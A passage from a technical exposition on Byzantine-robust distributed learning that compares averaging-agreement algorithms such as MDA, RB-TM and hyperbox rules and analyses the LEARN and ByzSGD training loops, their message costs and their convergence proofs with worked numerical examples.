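With n = 100, f = 10 and q = 90, the two terms of α are 10/80 = 0.125 and 20/90 ≈ 0.222. Their sum is 0.347, and dividing by ε̃ = 1/2 gives C ≈ 0.69. Honest vectors that the worker leaves out contribute more to this bound than faulty vectors that it lets in. C falls to 0.21 with n = 20f and rises to 2.67 with n = 7f. When faults are very rare, C approaches 3f/h, which is 1.5 times the smallest value that any asynchronous algorithm can achieve.

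The requirement n ≥ 6f + 1 is tight. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show how the adversary can stop MDA when n = 6f. Of the 5f honest workers, 2f hold −1, f hold 0 and 2f hold 1. For each worker at −1, the adversary delays f of the messages from workers at 1 and sends f copies of −2 + δ, where δ is a small positive number. Dropping the f remaining 1s leaves a diameter of 2 − δ, while dropping the faulty values leaves a diameter of 2, so the worker drops the 1s and moves to −1 + δ/4. The adversary mirrors this attack on the workers at 1, which move to 1 − δ/4. The spread shrinks only to 1 − δ/4 times its previous value, and the adversary can make δ as small as it likes.

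This weakness arises partly because faulty workers can send different vectors to different recipients. In a synchronous network with consistent broadcast, all the groups come from one global list of n vectors, so two groups of n − f differ in at most f members. Any shared member lies within Δ of every vector in both groups. The factor is then 2f/(n − f), which is below 1 whenever n > 3f. At n = 4f it equals 2/3, the value that Milentijević and Schmid list for synchronous MDA. Each group now omits at most f honest vectors, so α = 2f/h and C = 2f/(n − 3f). For n = 100 and f = 10, C is about 0.29.

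### The search for the tightest group

MDA's running time grows only linearly with vector length, because a worker computes each pairwise distance once. But the number of groups can make MDA too slow. There are 5.7 trillion groups when q = 90 and f = 10, and the number grows exponentially with q when f is a fixed share of q.

A worker can search faster than by trying every group. To check whether some group has diameter at most τ, it looks for two vectors more than τ apart. The group must exclude at least one of them, so the worker tries removing each in turn and repeats the check on the remaining vectors. It can remove only f vectors, so it explores at most 2ᶠ branches, or 1,024 for f = 10. Ninety vectors have 4,005 pairwise distances, and a binary search over these finds the smallest feasible τ in about 12 steps. This makes the example easy to compute, but the work can still double with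 every additional faulty worker.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also describe a variant with no search. Each worker discards the f vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest. At least q − f of the vectors it received are honest and lie within Δ of its own, so the q − f vectors it keeps do too. But two honest workers' own vectors can be Δ apart, so the faulty vectors they keep can differ by 3Δ instead of 2Δ. This raises the contraction factor to 5f/(n − 2f), and the variant needs n ≥ 7f + 1. For n = 100 and f = 10, the factor is 5/8. The shift stays small because the average of the workers' own vectors is x̄, and C is about 0.85. The variant assumes that each worker can rely on its own data and computations. Nearest-neighbour averaging, a later method, uses the same idea.

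### Why a median in place of the average can fail

The geometric median of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to them, and a single remote vector has little influence on it. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proved that MDA may still never converge if the geometric median replaces the average in step 3.

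Their attack works, for example, with n = 10 and f = 2. Four honest workers hold 0 and four hold 1. One faulty worker sends 0, but only to the workers at 0, and the other sends 1, but only to the workers at 1. A worker at 0 then has five 0s and four 1s, and it must select eight of these nine values. Every group of eight contains both a 0 and a 1, so all the groups have diameter 1. If the worker drops a 1, the median of the remaining five 0s and three 1s is 0, so the worker stays at 0. The workers at 1 likewise stay at 1, and the adversary can repeat the attack forever. If the workers averaged their selected values instead of taking the median, the same choices would move them to 3/8 and 5/8 and cut the spread from 1 to 1/4 in one round.

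The proof relies on ties, and a different rule for breaking them would defeat this attack. It still shows why medians are risky for agreement. Once more than half of a group's vectors are equal, the median is that vector, and the others have no effect on it.

The median is much safer for a trusted server, which needs only one output. Cambus and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper on validity conditions that the geometric median of all n vectors lies within 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) radii of the centre of the smallest ball around the honest vectors. For n = 100 and f = 10, that is 2.25 radii. The limit for one application of MDA is 1 + 2f/(n − f), or 1.22 radii for the same n and f.

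### Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean

The second algorithm of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, RB-TM, tolerates more faulty workers but needs more messages. It combines reliable broadcast with the witness mechanism of Abraham, Amit and Dolev. One round goes as follows:

1. Each worker sends its vector by reliable broadcast. When it has accepted n − f vectors, it sends everyone a list of them.
2. It counts another worker as a witness once it has itself accepted every vector on that worker's list. It waits for n − f witnesses.
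3. In each coordinate, it discards the f smallest and the f largest of the values it has accepted and averages the rest.

As in consistent broadcast, any two groups of n − f workers share an honest member, so any two honest workers have an honest witness in common. Both have accepted all n − f vectors on that witness's list. This overlap is enough for the proof, although the mechanism, unlike Gather, does not provide a single core that all workers share.

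The proof treats each coordinate separately. Of the n − f or more values that two workers have in common, trimming removes at most the f smallest and the f largest, so both workers keep at least n − 3f of the same values. Each keeps at most f others. Let m be the average of the shared values. The other values make up at most a share

f / (f + n − 3f) = f / (n − 2f)

of what each worker keeps. They can pull one worker's result from m towards the top of the honest range and the other's towards the bottom, so the two results differ by at most f/(n − 2f) times the width of the range. This contraction factor is below 1 whenever n > 3f. For n = 100 and f = 10 it is 1/8, much better than the 1/2 of MDA. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that no asynchronous algorithm can achieve averaging agreement with n ≤ 3f.

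To bound the shift, suppose a worker keeps M values in some coordinate. Of the values it received, f + k are no larger than the k-th smallest kept value, and at most f of those come from faulty workers, so the k-th smallest kept value is at least as large as the k-th smallest honest value. The worker's result is therefore at least the average of the M smallest honest values and, by symmetry, at most the average of the M largest. Since M ≥ h − 2f, each of these averages omits at most 2f honest values, so it differs from the average of all honest values by at most 2f/h times the width of their range.

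Later rounds cannot add to this, because once all honest workers lie within an interval in some coordinate, trimming keeps them there. After the first round, every honest worker is in a box around x̄ that extends 2f/h of the honest range to each side in every coordinate, and stays there. So this proof, unlike the one for MDA, does not have to add up the shifts of all the rounds.

It remains to convert ranges into Euclidean distances. Treat the d ranges as the entries of one vector. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that its length is at most 2√h · Δ, however large d is. Multiplying by 2f/h gives their constant,

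C = 4f / √h.

The conversion also affects the number of rounds, because the ranges must shrink by an extra factor of order √h before the spread is guaranteed to halve. For n = 100 and f = 10, the paper's formulas give five rounds for RB-TM and two for MDA to halve the spread.

### Does the trimmed mean get worse as workers are added?

The constant 4f/√h is about 4.2 for n = 100 and f = 10, six times the value for MDA. If f is a fixed share of n, the constant grows like √n. With a tenth of the workers faulty, it is 13 for a thousand workers and 42 for ten thousand, while MDA's stays at 0.69. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the averaging constant of RB-TM is larger than MDA's by a factor of order √h.

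That growth comes from the last step of the proof, not from the algorithm. The range of a coordinate depends only on its largest and smallest values, and the conversion is worst when a different pair of workers holds those values in every coordinate. But a trimmed mean can shift by the full 2f/h of the range only if many workers are far from the average in the same coordinate, and the spread limits the number of coordinates where that can happen.

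A sharper bound follows from using the mean squared deviation instead. Let sᵢ² be the mean squared deviation of the h honest values in coordinate i. The average of any M of these values differs from the average of all h by at most

sᵢ · √((h − M)/M).

With M ≥ h − 2f, every worker's result in coordinate i is within sᵢ√(2f/(h − 2f)) of the honest average. As before, later rounds cannot leave this interval. The sum of sᵢ² over all coordinates is the mean-square spread, which is at most Δ²/2. Squaring the limits and adding them up therefore gives

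C ≤ √(f / (h − 2f)) = √(f / (n − 3f)).

This depends only on the share of workers that are faulty. It equals 0.38 when a tenth are faulty, whether there are a hundred workers or ten thousand.

An example shows that the new bound is fairly tight. In it, 90 honest workers form nine groups of ten. The workers in group k hold a vector with a 1 in coordinate k and 0 everywhere else, and ten faulty workers send only zeros. Trimming removes all the 1s in each of the nine coordinates, so every worker outputs zero. The honest average was 1/9 in each coordinate, so its length was 1/3. Since the initial spread was √2, the average has shifted by about 0.24 times the spread.

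When faults are rare, MDA's constant is close to 3f/h, which is smaller than √(f/h). On these bounds, MDA is better than RB-TM only if fewer than about 6% of the workers are faulty.

### Hyperbox rules

Another family of rules tries to stay close to the honest average, or to the honest median, while satisfying box validity. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) introduced the version for the average. A worker computes two boxes with sides parallel to the axes:

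- The trimmed box holds the values that remain in each coordinate after the worker discards, at each end, as many values as could be faulty. A worker that has received m vectors discards m − (n − f).
- The centroid box is the smallest box that contains the average of every group of n − f received vectors.

The two boxes always overlap, and the worker moves to the midpoint of the overlap. The worker can find the centroid box without going through all the groups, because the box's ends in each coordinate are the averages of the n − f smallest and the n − f largest values. The rule works when n > 3f and runs in polynomial time.

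Its published guarantee is a "2√d-approximation" of the honest average, meaning that its error is at most 2√d times the radius of the smallest ball containing the averages of all groups of n − f vectors. Any of these groups could be the honest one. A distant faulty vector enlarges the ball, and the permitted error grows with it. The factor 2√d therefore differs from an averaging constant, which compares the error only with the honest spread, a quantity the adversary cannot inflate. The approximation factor measures how well a rule does compared with the best possible guess from the same list of vectors.

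In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) lowered the factor to 2√min(n, d) and showed that one round of RB-TM also achieves it. For a hundred workers and a million parameters, the factor drops from 2,000 to 20. They also proved a factor of 2 for MDA. MDA outputs one of the candidate averages, and the true honest average is also a candidate if exactly f workers are faulty. Both lie in the ball, so they are at most two radii apart.

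Cambus and colleagues' 2025 paper on agreement algorithms adapts the hyperbox rule to the geometric median, as an alternative to taking the median after a minimum-diameter selection. The second box now contains the geometric median of every group of n − f vectors. The approximation factor is again 2√d, relative to the ball around these candidate medians. Each entry of a geometric median depends on all the coordinates, so a worker can no longer find the ends of the box by sorting. Following the definition, it has to compute the geometric median of every group.

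The paper also states that each round at least halves the longest side of the box around the honest vectors. Its proof compares the midpoints of two workers' trimmed boxes, but the workers move to the midpoints of the overlaps, which can be farther apart. Suppose n = 4, f = 1 and the three honest vectors, in 17 dimensions, are the origin, (1, ½, …, ½) and (1, −½, …, −½). The angle at the origin between the other two vectors is about 127°. When a triangle has an angle of 120° or more, its geometric median is the corner at that angle, so here it is the origin.

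- One honest worker hears nothing from the faulty worker. It has only one group of three vectors, so it moves to the origin.
- Another receives the faulty vector (1, 0, …, 0). After trimming, its box consists of that single point, so it moves there.

The two workers are still 1 apart in the first coordinate, and the longest side of the box was 1 at the start. The rule therefore does not always halve the longest side in one round, although the example does not rule out convergence over many rounds.

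### From enclosing balls to an averaging constant

Procedures that guarantee enclosing-ball validity also solve averaging agreement. If every output lies within c radii of the centre of the initial honest ball, then so does their average ȳ, which is therefore at most c + 1 radii from x̄. Jung's theorem limits the radius to less than Δ/√2, so

C ≤ (c + 1)/√2.

Milentijević and Schmid do not state an averaging constant, but their synchronous ball-inflation algorithm has c = √6, which gives the limit of 2.44 mentioned earlier. Their asynchronous algorithm for n > 4f has c = 2√10, which gives a limit of 5.18. The first inequality of averaging agreement also holds, because the radius shrinks by a fixed factor in every round. The synchronous factor is √3/2, so eight rounds are enough to halve the diameter, and each further halving takes about five more.

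This conversion can be very loose. Since c is at least 1, it never gives a constant below √2, however small the fraction of faulty workers. Milentijević and Schmid derive c = 7 for synchronous MDA with n > 4f, which would convert to C ≤ 5.7. Direct calculation for MDA with consistent broadcast gives C = 2f/(n − 3f), which is below 2 when n > 4f.

The trimmed mean also has a smaller bound than ball inflation in a synchronous network. There each worker receives all h honest vectors and can fill in its own vector for any that are missing, so it always has n values per coordinate and keeps M = n − 2f = h − f of them. The argument with mean squared deviations now gives

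C ≤ √(f / (2(n − 2f))),

which is below 0.71 for every n > 3f. Box validity alone would allow a shift of about √(h/2) times the spread in the worst case, which occurs when the honest vectors are h different unit vectors and every worker moves to the far corner of their box. Averaging the values that survive the first trimming confines the workers to a much smaller box. If n is close to 3f, repeated trimmed means converge slowly, but from the second round on the workers can use the sampling rule of Dolev and colleagues, which at least halves each coordinate's range. Since its outputs also stay within the honest range, the bound on C still holds.

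For n = 100 and f = 10, the bounds compare as follows.

| Procedure | Network | Requirement | What one round guarantees | C at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | asynchronous | n > 6f | spread × 1/2 | 0.69 |
| MDA variant, distance to own vector | asynchronous | n > 7f | spread × 5/8 | 0.85 |
| RB-TM | asynchronous | n > 3f | coordinate ranges × 1/8 | 4.2 as published, 0.38 with the sharper bound |
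| MDA with consistent broadcast | synchronous | n > 3f | spread × 2/9 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | synchronous | n > 3f | coordinate ranges × 1/8 | 0.25 |
| Ball inflation | synchronous | n > 3f | radius × 3/4 | 1.84 |

Ball inflation's guarantee does not depend on the choice of axes, but the trimmed mean has the stronger guarantee on how far the honest average can shift, and it only has to sort a hundred numbers per coordinate. In an asynchronous network, the choice between MDA and RB-TM depends mainly on the number of faults and how much communication is acceptable. MDA sends each vector once per round and needs no broadcast protocol, but it fails if a sixth of the workers are faulty. RB-TM tolerates almost a third but needs several exchanges in every round.

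## Where do the agreement rounds go in the training loop?

Averaging agreement works on any set of vectors, so workers can use it during training to bring their gradients, their parameters, or both closer together. LEARN, the serverless training algorithm of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, runs it on both in every iteration.

### LEARN line by line

The user picks an accuracy target δ, which limits how far apart the final models may be and how far the final gradient may exceed CK, the averaging constant times the heterogeneity. From δ and bounds on the constants of the problem, every worker computes the same learning rate, η = δ/(12L), and the same number of iterations T. Loose bounds are safe, but they make T larger. Training then goes as follows:

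1. Every worker starts from the same random parameters θ₁, generated from a seed that all workers share.
2. In iteration t, worker j computes a gradient gₜ⁽ʲ⁾ at its own parameters θₜ⁽ʲ⁾, using a batch of bₜ data points.
3. The workers run averaging agreement on these gradients with N = ⌈log₂ t⌉, and worker j obtains γₜ⁽ʲ⁾.
4. Worker j takes the step φₜ⁽ʲ⁾ = θₜ⁽ʲ⁾ − ηγₜ⁽ʲ⁾.
5. The workers run averaging agreement on the vectors φₜ⁽ʲ⁾ with N = 1. The results are the new parameters θₜ₊₁⁽ʲ⁾.
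6. After T iterations, the workers use a shared seed to draw one iteration at random, and each returns the parameters it had then.

Faulty workers can interfere only in steps 3 and 5, because everything else happens inside a single machine. Step 3 reduces the spread of the gradients by a factor of at least t, since 2ᴺ ≥ t, and step 5 halves the spread of the parameters. Each agreement call can also shift the average of its input vectors by up to C times their spread.

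The last step is there for the proof, which bounds the average squared gradient over all iterations. This average equals the expected squared gradient at an iteration drawn at random. The workers share a seed so that they all return models from the same iteration. However, the argument requires the draw to be independent of the attack, and faulty workers that know the seed in advance could time an attack for the chosen iteration. Using a random number published only after training would avoid this problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that returning the last iteration may be more efficient in practice, but their proof does not cover it.

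### What happens without one of the agreement calls?

Suppose the spread of the honest gradients is at most G in every iteration. G includes both heterogeneity and gradient noise.

Without step 3, each worker would follow its own gradient, so the parameters could move ηG further apart in every iteration before step 5 halved their spread. A spread of Δ at the start of an iteration would become at most (Δ + ηG)/2 at the end. The spread would therefore settle at up to ηG instead of shrinking towards zero, and would be up to 2ηG just before each agreement on parameters. The adversary could then shift the average by 2CηG, which has the same effect as an error of 2CG in the gradient.

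Without step 5, nothing would pull the parameters back together. The gradients still differ by up to G/t after step 3, so iteration t could add ηG/t to the spread. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand iterations and 14.4 after a million. Differences from other causes, such as rounding errors, would also remain.

| Agreement in each iteration | Long-run bound on parameter spread | Long-run bound on gradient error from agreement |
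|---|---|---|
| Gradients and parameters (LEARN) | about ηG/t | CG |
| Parameters only, N = 1 | ηG | 2CG |
| Gradients only, N = ⌈log₂ t⌉ | about ηG · ln t | CG, plus an error that grows with the spread |

The calculation also suggests a design that needs less communication. If the workers skipped step 3 but ran step 5 with N = 4, the spread would settle at ηG/15 and the error at 16/15 · CG, only 7% above LEARN's bound. The number of rounds would stay fixed instead of growing with t. The workers therefore probably don't need to agree on gradients, even when their data differ, as long as they agree closely enough on parameters.

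Agreement on gradients alone is harder to justify. The training loop in the 2025 paper on agreement algorithms by Cambus and colleagues runs log t agreement rounds on the gradients in iteration t, then updates the models without agreement on parameters. But in LEARN, log₂ t is the required precision, not the number of rounds. The two are equal only if every round halves the spread, which the hyperbox rule does not always do. Even with that precision, small differences between the models could accumulate, as in the last row of the table.

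### Counting the messages

The number of rounds depends on the agreement procedure. For minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), El-Mhamdi and colleagues use

⌈N · ln 2 / ε̃⌉

rounds, where 1 − ε̃ is the contraction factor. With n = 100 and f = 10, ε̃ is 1/2. At t = 1,000, the agreement on gradients has N = 10 and takes ⌈13.9⌉ = 14 rounds. The agreement on parameters has N = 1 and takes ⌈1.4⌉ = 2.

In each of these 16 rounds, every worker sends a vector to the 99 others, which makes 9,900 messages per round and 158,400 per iteration. If the model has a million four-byte parameters, each worker uploads about 6.3 gigabytes per iteration. Each worker also has to search for the tightest group of vectors 16 times. Plain averaging without a server would need one round.

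The formula gives somewhat more rounds than needed because it relies on the inequality ln(1 − ε̃) ≤ −ε̃. In this example, each round is guaranteed to halve the spread, so ten rounds for the gradients and one for the parameters would be enough, for a total of 11 instead of 16.

The number of rounds per iteration grows slowly during training. Each doubling of t adds 1 to N, so by the formula the millionth iteration would take 30 rounds, 28 of them for the gradients. The first thousand iterations take 14,812 rounds in total. RB-TM takes a similar number of rounds per iteration (12 for the gradients and five for the parameters at t = 1,000), but each round involves several exchanges.

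### Why the batches grow

Gradient noise matters more in LEARN than in ordinary distributed SGD because the adversary can use it to shift the average. Suppose all honest workers have the same parameters and data distribution, so their gradients differ only through sampling. If each gradient has noise variance σ²/b, the root-mean-square distance between two of them is √2 · σ/√b, or 0.14σ for b = 100. The spread, which is the greatest distance between any two, is usually larger. For n = 100 and f = 10, MDA's constant is 0.69, so even a spread of 0.14σ allows a shift of about 0.1σ, while the noise in the average of the 90 honest gradients is only about 0.01σ.

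A shift of this size does little harm early in training because the true gradient is usually large, but it could outweigh the small gradient near the end. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set bₜ = t at first and, for a given target, stop increasing the batch size once it reaches order 1/δ².

Higher accuracy still requires much more computation. The number of iterations is of order 1/δ³ and the batch size is of order 1/δ², so each worker processes a number of data points of order 1/δ⁵. Halving δ therefore requires about 32 times as much gradient computation.

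### Workers with the same data distribution

If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, K is zero, and honest workers' gradients differ only because of noise and differences between their models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simpler algorithm for this case, HOM-LEARN, omits step 3. Each worker takes a step along its own gradient, and then the workers run one agreement on parameters with N = 1.

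This is the second row of the table, except that G shrinks as the batches grow and the models get closer to each other. The spread and the extra gradient error therefore go to zero, and HOM-LEARN can make the expected squared gradient as small as desired. With 100 workers and ten faults, the formula for MDA gives two rounds per iteration, or 2,000 rounds in the first thousand iterations, which is less than a seventh of LEARN's total.

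HOM-LEARN still needs growing batches. With constant-size batches, the noise would keep pushing the models apart, and their spread would settle at a level that depends on the noise and the learning rate.

### One trusted server

A trusted server removes the need for agreement on parameters because it sends every worker the same model. It can also apply MDA to the gradients just once, because its output doesn't have to agree with any others. With 100 workers, an iteration takes 200 messages, one in each direction per worker, instead of 158,400.

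The server also roughly halves the adversary's influence. With only one application of MDA, shifts cannot add up over several rounds, so the bound for n = 100 and f = 10 falls from 0.69 to 0.35 times the spread.

### Several servers, some of them faulty

ByzSGD, an earlier algorithm by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, keeps the division between servers and workers but replicates the server. There are nₚ servers, at most fₚ of them faulty, in addition to n workers with at most f faulty. All workers draw their data from the same distribution. The honest servers start with identical parameters, and each iteration has three steps:

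1. Every server sends its parameters to every worker. A worker waits for qₚ of these vectors and takes their median in each coordinate.
2. The worker computes a gradient at the resulting parameters and sends it to every server.
3. Each server waits for q gradients, applies MDA once and updates its own parameters.

The servers do not communicate with each other in most iterations, so their parameters can drift apart. Every T iterations, they exchange parameters, and each server replaces its own with the coordinate-wise median of qₚ parameter vectors. Here T is the interval between exchanges, not the length of training.

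El-Mhamdi and colleagues limit the interval T to at most 1/(3η₁L), where η₁ is the initial learning rate. They used T = 333 in their experiments, which is the limit if, say, L = 1 and η₁ = 0.001. The derivation ignores gradient noise by assuming that two workers' gradient estimates differ by at most L times the distance between their parameters. Under this assumption, servers that start with identical parameters would never drift apart, so the limit is better treated as a rule of thumb.

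ByzSGD requires n ≥ 3f + 1 workers and nₚ ≥ 3fₚ + 2 servers. A system with 100 workers and 32 servers tolerates up to 33 faulty workers and 10 faulty servers. These limits apply separately, so 11 faulty servers are too many even if every worker is honest.

The median can also fail to bring the servers closer together if the adversary controls message delays. Suppose one of five servers is faulty and the honest ones hold 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each waits for four values, including its own. The adversary delays messages so that a server at 0 receives both 0s and only one 1, and the faulty server sends it another 0. The median of 0, 0, 0 and 1 is 0, so the server does not move. If the adversary also does the reverse to the servers at 1, and repeats both attacks every round, the two groups never get closer.

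To rule this out, ByzSGD assumes that message delays are partly random. In each exchange, every possible pattern of who hears from whom among the honest servers must have probability at least ρ > 0. The proof considers a pattern in which all the servers hear mostly from servers whose values lie in the same half of a coordinate's range. The range then shrinks to at most 3/4 of its width, and under any other pattern it does not grow. The expected range after each exchange is therefore at most 1 − ρ/4 times the range before it. LEARN makes no such assumption, and its guarantees hold even if the adversary chooses every delay.

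The detailed proof does not cover the stated threshold for servers. It assumes that qₚ is at least 2fₚ + 2 and at most half the number of honest servers, which together require nₚ ≥ 5fₚ + 4, or nine servers for one fault. The gap is easy to close if each server waits for qₚ = nₚ − fₚ vectors. In one of the possible patterns, every honest server then receives vectors from all the honest servers and no faulty ones, so they all compute the same median and the spread drops to zero. The expected factor is then at most 1 − ρ.

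However, ρ can be very small. Five servers with one fault have 256 possible patterns, so ρ is at most 1/256, and the bound needs at least 178 exchanges to guarantee that the expected spread halves. With T = 333, that is about 59,000 iterations. For 32 servers with ten faults, there are 2⁴⁴⁰ patterns, and the guarantee has no practical value. Actual contraction is probably much faster, since many other patterns also bring the servers together. The convergence theorem also assumes that the gradient at every honest server stays above a limit that includes a term proportional to 1/ρ, yet concludes that the gradient tends to zero. At best, this shows that training makes progress until the gradient reaches that limit.

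ByzSGD's advantage is that it sends few messages. With 100 workers and 32 servers, an iteration takes 6,400 messages, plus 992 whenever the servers exchange parameters. HOM-LEARN, which also assumes identically distributed data, takes 19,800 messages per iteration with 100 workers and ten faults.

In a synchronous network, ByzSGD needs only n ≥ 2f + 1 workers and even fewer messages. Each worker downloads the model from one server at a time. It rejects the model if it is too far from the one the worker predicted using its own last gradient, or if the gradient computed at the downloaded model has changed unusually fast compared with earlier iterations. After a rejection, the worker tries the next server. If every worker accepts the first model it downloads, the number of messages falls from 6,400 to 3,300.

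## How is the spread of the honest parameters bounded?

The standard proof that the spread stays small uses a recursive inequality, which bounds the spread after an iteration in terms of the spread before it. Without gradient noise, the proof takes only a few lines.

### The recursion without noise

Suppose the workers agree on parameters only, and each agreement call multiplies the spread by at most r < 1. Let s be the parameter spread at the start of an iteration. Each worker's gradient at its own parameters differs by at most Ls from its gradient at the honest average θ̄. At θ̄, the workers' gradients differ from each other by at most K. Two honest gradients are therefore at most K + 2Ls apart. A step with learning rate η raises the spread to at most s + η(K + 2Ls), and agreement then reduces it to

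s′ ≤ r(s + η(K + 2Ls)) = r(1 + 2ηL)s + rηK.

The term with K is a constant input. The term 2ηL is feedback: workers with different parameters compute different gradients, which can push their parameters further apart. The bound stays finite if

r(1 + 2ηL) < 1,

which is the same as η < (1 − r)/(2rL). The spread then settles at no more than

rηK / (1 − r(1 + 2ηL)).

To see the effect of r alone, we ignore the feedback and let each step add a fixed ηG = 0.1 to the spread. The spread after agreement then tends to 0.1r/(1 − r), which is 0.1 for r = 1/2 and 0.9 for r = 0.9. When r = 0.9, agreement removes only a tenth of the spread, so the spread levels off when each step raises it from 0.9 to 1.0 and agreement brings it back to 0.9.

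Feedback weakens the bound most when r is close to 1. With ηK = 0.1 and ηL = 0.05, the limit is 0.11 for r = 1/2, hardly more than before. For r = 0.9 it is 9, because r(1 + 2ηL) is 0.99. Raising ηL to 0.06 makes that product 1.008, and the recursion no longer gives any bound.

The factor 2 in the condition comes from bounding the difference between two workers' gradients through θ̄. Comparing both gradients at one worker's parameters instead gives the bound K + Ls, which relaxes the condition to r(1 + ηL) < 1. Workers can still move apart when this weaker condition fails. Near the local maximum of the double-well loss (θ² − 1)², the gradient is about −4θ, so each step multiplies the distance between two workers by about 1 + 4η. If agreement achieves only its guaranteed factor r and r(1 + 4η) is above 1, the workers move apart until they leave that region.

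A smaller learning rate or more agreement rounds per iteration will satisfy the condition. If each round multiplies the spread by 0.9, seven rounds give r = 0.48. Neither remedy helps if r = 1, as in the attack by Cambus and colleagues on the geometric median of a minimum-diameter group.

### Making the input shrink

A constant input leaves a constant spread. One way to drive the spread to zero is to lower the learning rate over time. If iteration t uses ηₜ and there is no feedback, applying the recursion repeatedly gives

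sₜ₊₁ ≤ rᵗs₁ + G(rηₜ + r²ηₜ₋₁ + r³ηₜ₋₂ + …).

The effect of each step shrinks by a factor of r per iteration. *Constrained Consensus* (2008), which studies networks without faulty workers, proves that the sum of these shrinking effects tends to zero whenever the learning rate does. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) derives a bound of the same form for agents that each hold one number, some of which are faulty agents.

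LEARN instead keeps η constant and uses agreement on gradients to reduce the input in iteration t from ηG to ηG/t. The table shows the spread at the start of iteration t if all workers start with the same parameters, ηG = 0.1 and there is no feedback.

| t | r = 1/2, input 0.1 | r = 0.9, input 0.1 | r = 1/2, input 0.1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.310 | 0.033 |
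| 10 | 0.100 | 0.551 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.001 |

### Adding noise: Young's inequality

Gradient noise makes the spread random, and the usual assumption about noise bounds its variance, which is an average of squares. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore track the expected squared spread. Squaring a sum produces a cross term, which they remove with a form of Young's inequality. For any vectors u and v and any a > 0,

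‖u + v‖² ≤ (1 + a)‖u‖² + (1 + 1/a)‖v‖².

The right-hand side minus the left is ‖√a·u − v/√a‖², which cannot be negative. The same inequality holds for the squared spreads of two families of vectors.

The choice of a determines which term has a factor close to 1, and a small a is best when u is the larger vector. For example, if u and v point the same way and have lengths 10 and 1, the squared length of their sum is 121. The bound is 202 with a = 1, but with a = 0.1 it is 110 + 11 = 121, which is exact.

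### How far apart are the stochastic gradients?

Lemma 4 of the LEARN proof bounds the spread of the gradients before any agreement. It splits worker j's gradient into three parts:

gₜ⁽ʲ⁾ = ∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ̄ₜ) + [∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θₜ⁽ʲ⁾) − ∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ̄ₜ)] + ξₜ⁽ʲ⁾

- The gradients at the common point θ̄ₜ have spread at most K.
- The corrections in brackets have spread at most 2LΔ(θₜ).
- The noise vectors ξₜ⁽ʲ⁾ have an expected squared spread of at most 4hσₜ², where σₜ² = σ²/bₜ.

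Young's inequality with a = αₜ separates the first part from the other two, and a = 1 separates those two from each other. The result is

E Δ(gₜ)² ≤ (1 + αₜ)K² + 8(1 + 1/αₜ)(L²Δ(θₜ)² + hσₜ²).

El-Mhamdi and colleagues replace 8(1 + 1/αₜ) by the slightly larger 16ᾱ/αₜ, where ᾱ = max{1, σ}.

The proof uses αₜ = max{1/√t, σₜ}. αₜ has to become small because the factor 1 + αₜ carries over into the final guarantee, which may exceed CK only slightly. But 1/αₜ multiplies the other terms, so αₜ must not shrink too fast. Since αₜ is at least σₜ, the ratio σₜ²/αₜ is at most σₜ, so the noise term still falls as the batches grow. Since αₜ is also at least 1/√t, the squared parameter spread is multiplied by at most a constant times √t, which is harmless because the squared spread turns out to fall like 1/t².

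### Why the noise term contains the number of workers

The spread of the noise is at most twice the length of the longest noise vector, so the squared spread is at most four times the largest squared length. The proof bounds the largest squared length by the sum of the squared lengths over all h honest workers, which is at most hσₜ² in expectation. The expected squared spread is therefore at most 4hσₜ².

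If only the variance is known, a factor of order h is unavoidable. Suppose each worker's noise is zero except with probability 1/h, when it has squared length hσₜ² and a random direction. Each worker's variance is then σₜ². With 90 workers, at least one has nonzero noise 63% of the time, so the expected largest squared length is about 0.63hσₜ².

Less extreme noise produces a much smaller spread. If the noise is distributed evenly over many coordinates, any two independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and about √2·σₜ apart. The squared spread is then close to 2σₜ², whereas the bound for 90 workers is 360σₜ².

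The factor also affects how much computation training needs in theory. When the number of honest workers, h, is large, the convergence proof requires batches large enough to make the standard deviation of the noise inversely proportional to h. Variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so doubling the number of honest workers means using batches four times as large.

### From one iteration to the next

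Lemma 7 is the recursion itself. Agreement on gradients reduces their squared spread by a factor of at least t². Applying Young's inequality with a = 1 to the step θ − ηγ then bounds the squared parameter spread by 2Δ(θₜ)² + 2η²Δ(gₜ)²/t². Agreement on parameters divides this by four:

E Δ(θₜ₊₁)² ≤ ½Δ(θₜ)² + (η²/2t²)Δ(gₜ)².

The expectation is over only the randomness of the agreement procedure. The inequality holds for every set of gradients, so it holds even if the adversary sees the noise before choosing its messages.

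Squaring might seem to waste something, because halving the spread should divide its square by four, not two. In fact it does not change the limit. For a general factor r and an input of ηG, the choice a = (1 − r)/r gives

s′² ≤ rs² + r²η²G²/(1 − r),

and s settles at rηG/(1 − r), exactly as in the unsquared recursion. For r = 1/2 this choice is a = 1. With weaker agreement, a = 1 can fail: for r = 0.9 it would multiply the squared spread by 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 in every iteration.

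### Recent inputs and old inputs

Let uₜ be the expected squared parameter spread at the start of iteration t. Inserting the gradient bound into the recursion gives uₜ₊₁ ≤ ρₜuₜ + cₜ, with

ρₜ = ½ + 8ᾱL²η²/(αₜt²)  and  cₜ ≤ η²B/(2t²),

where B = (1 + ᾱ)K² + 16hᾱ² does not depend on t.

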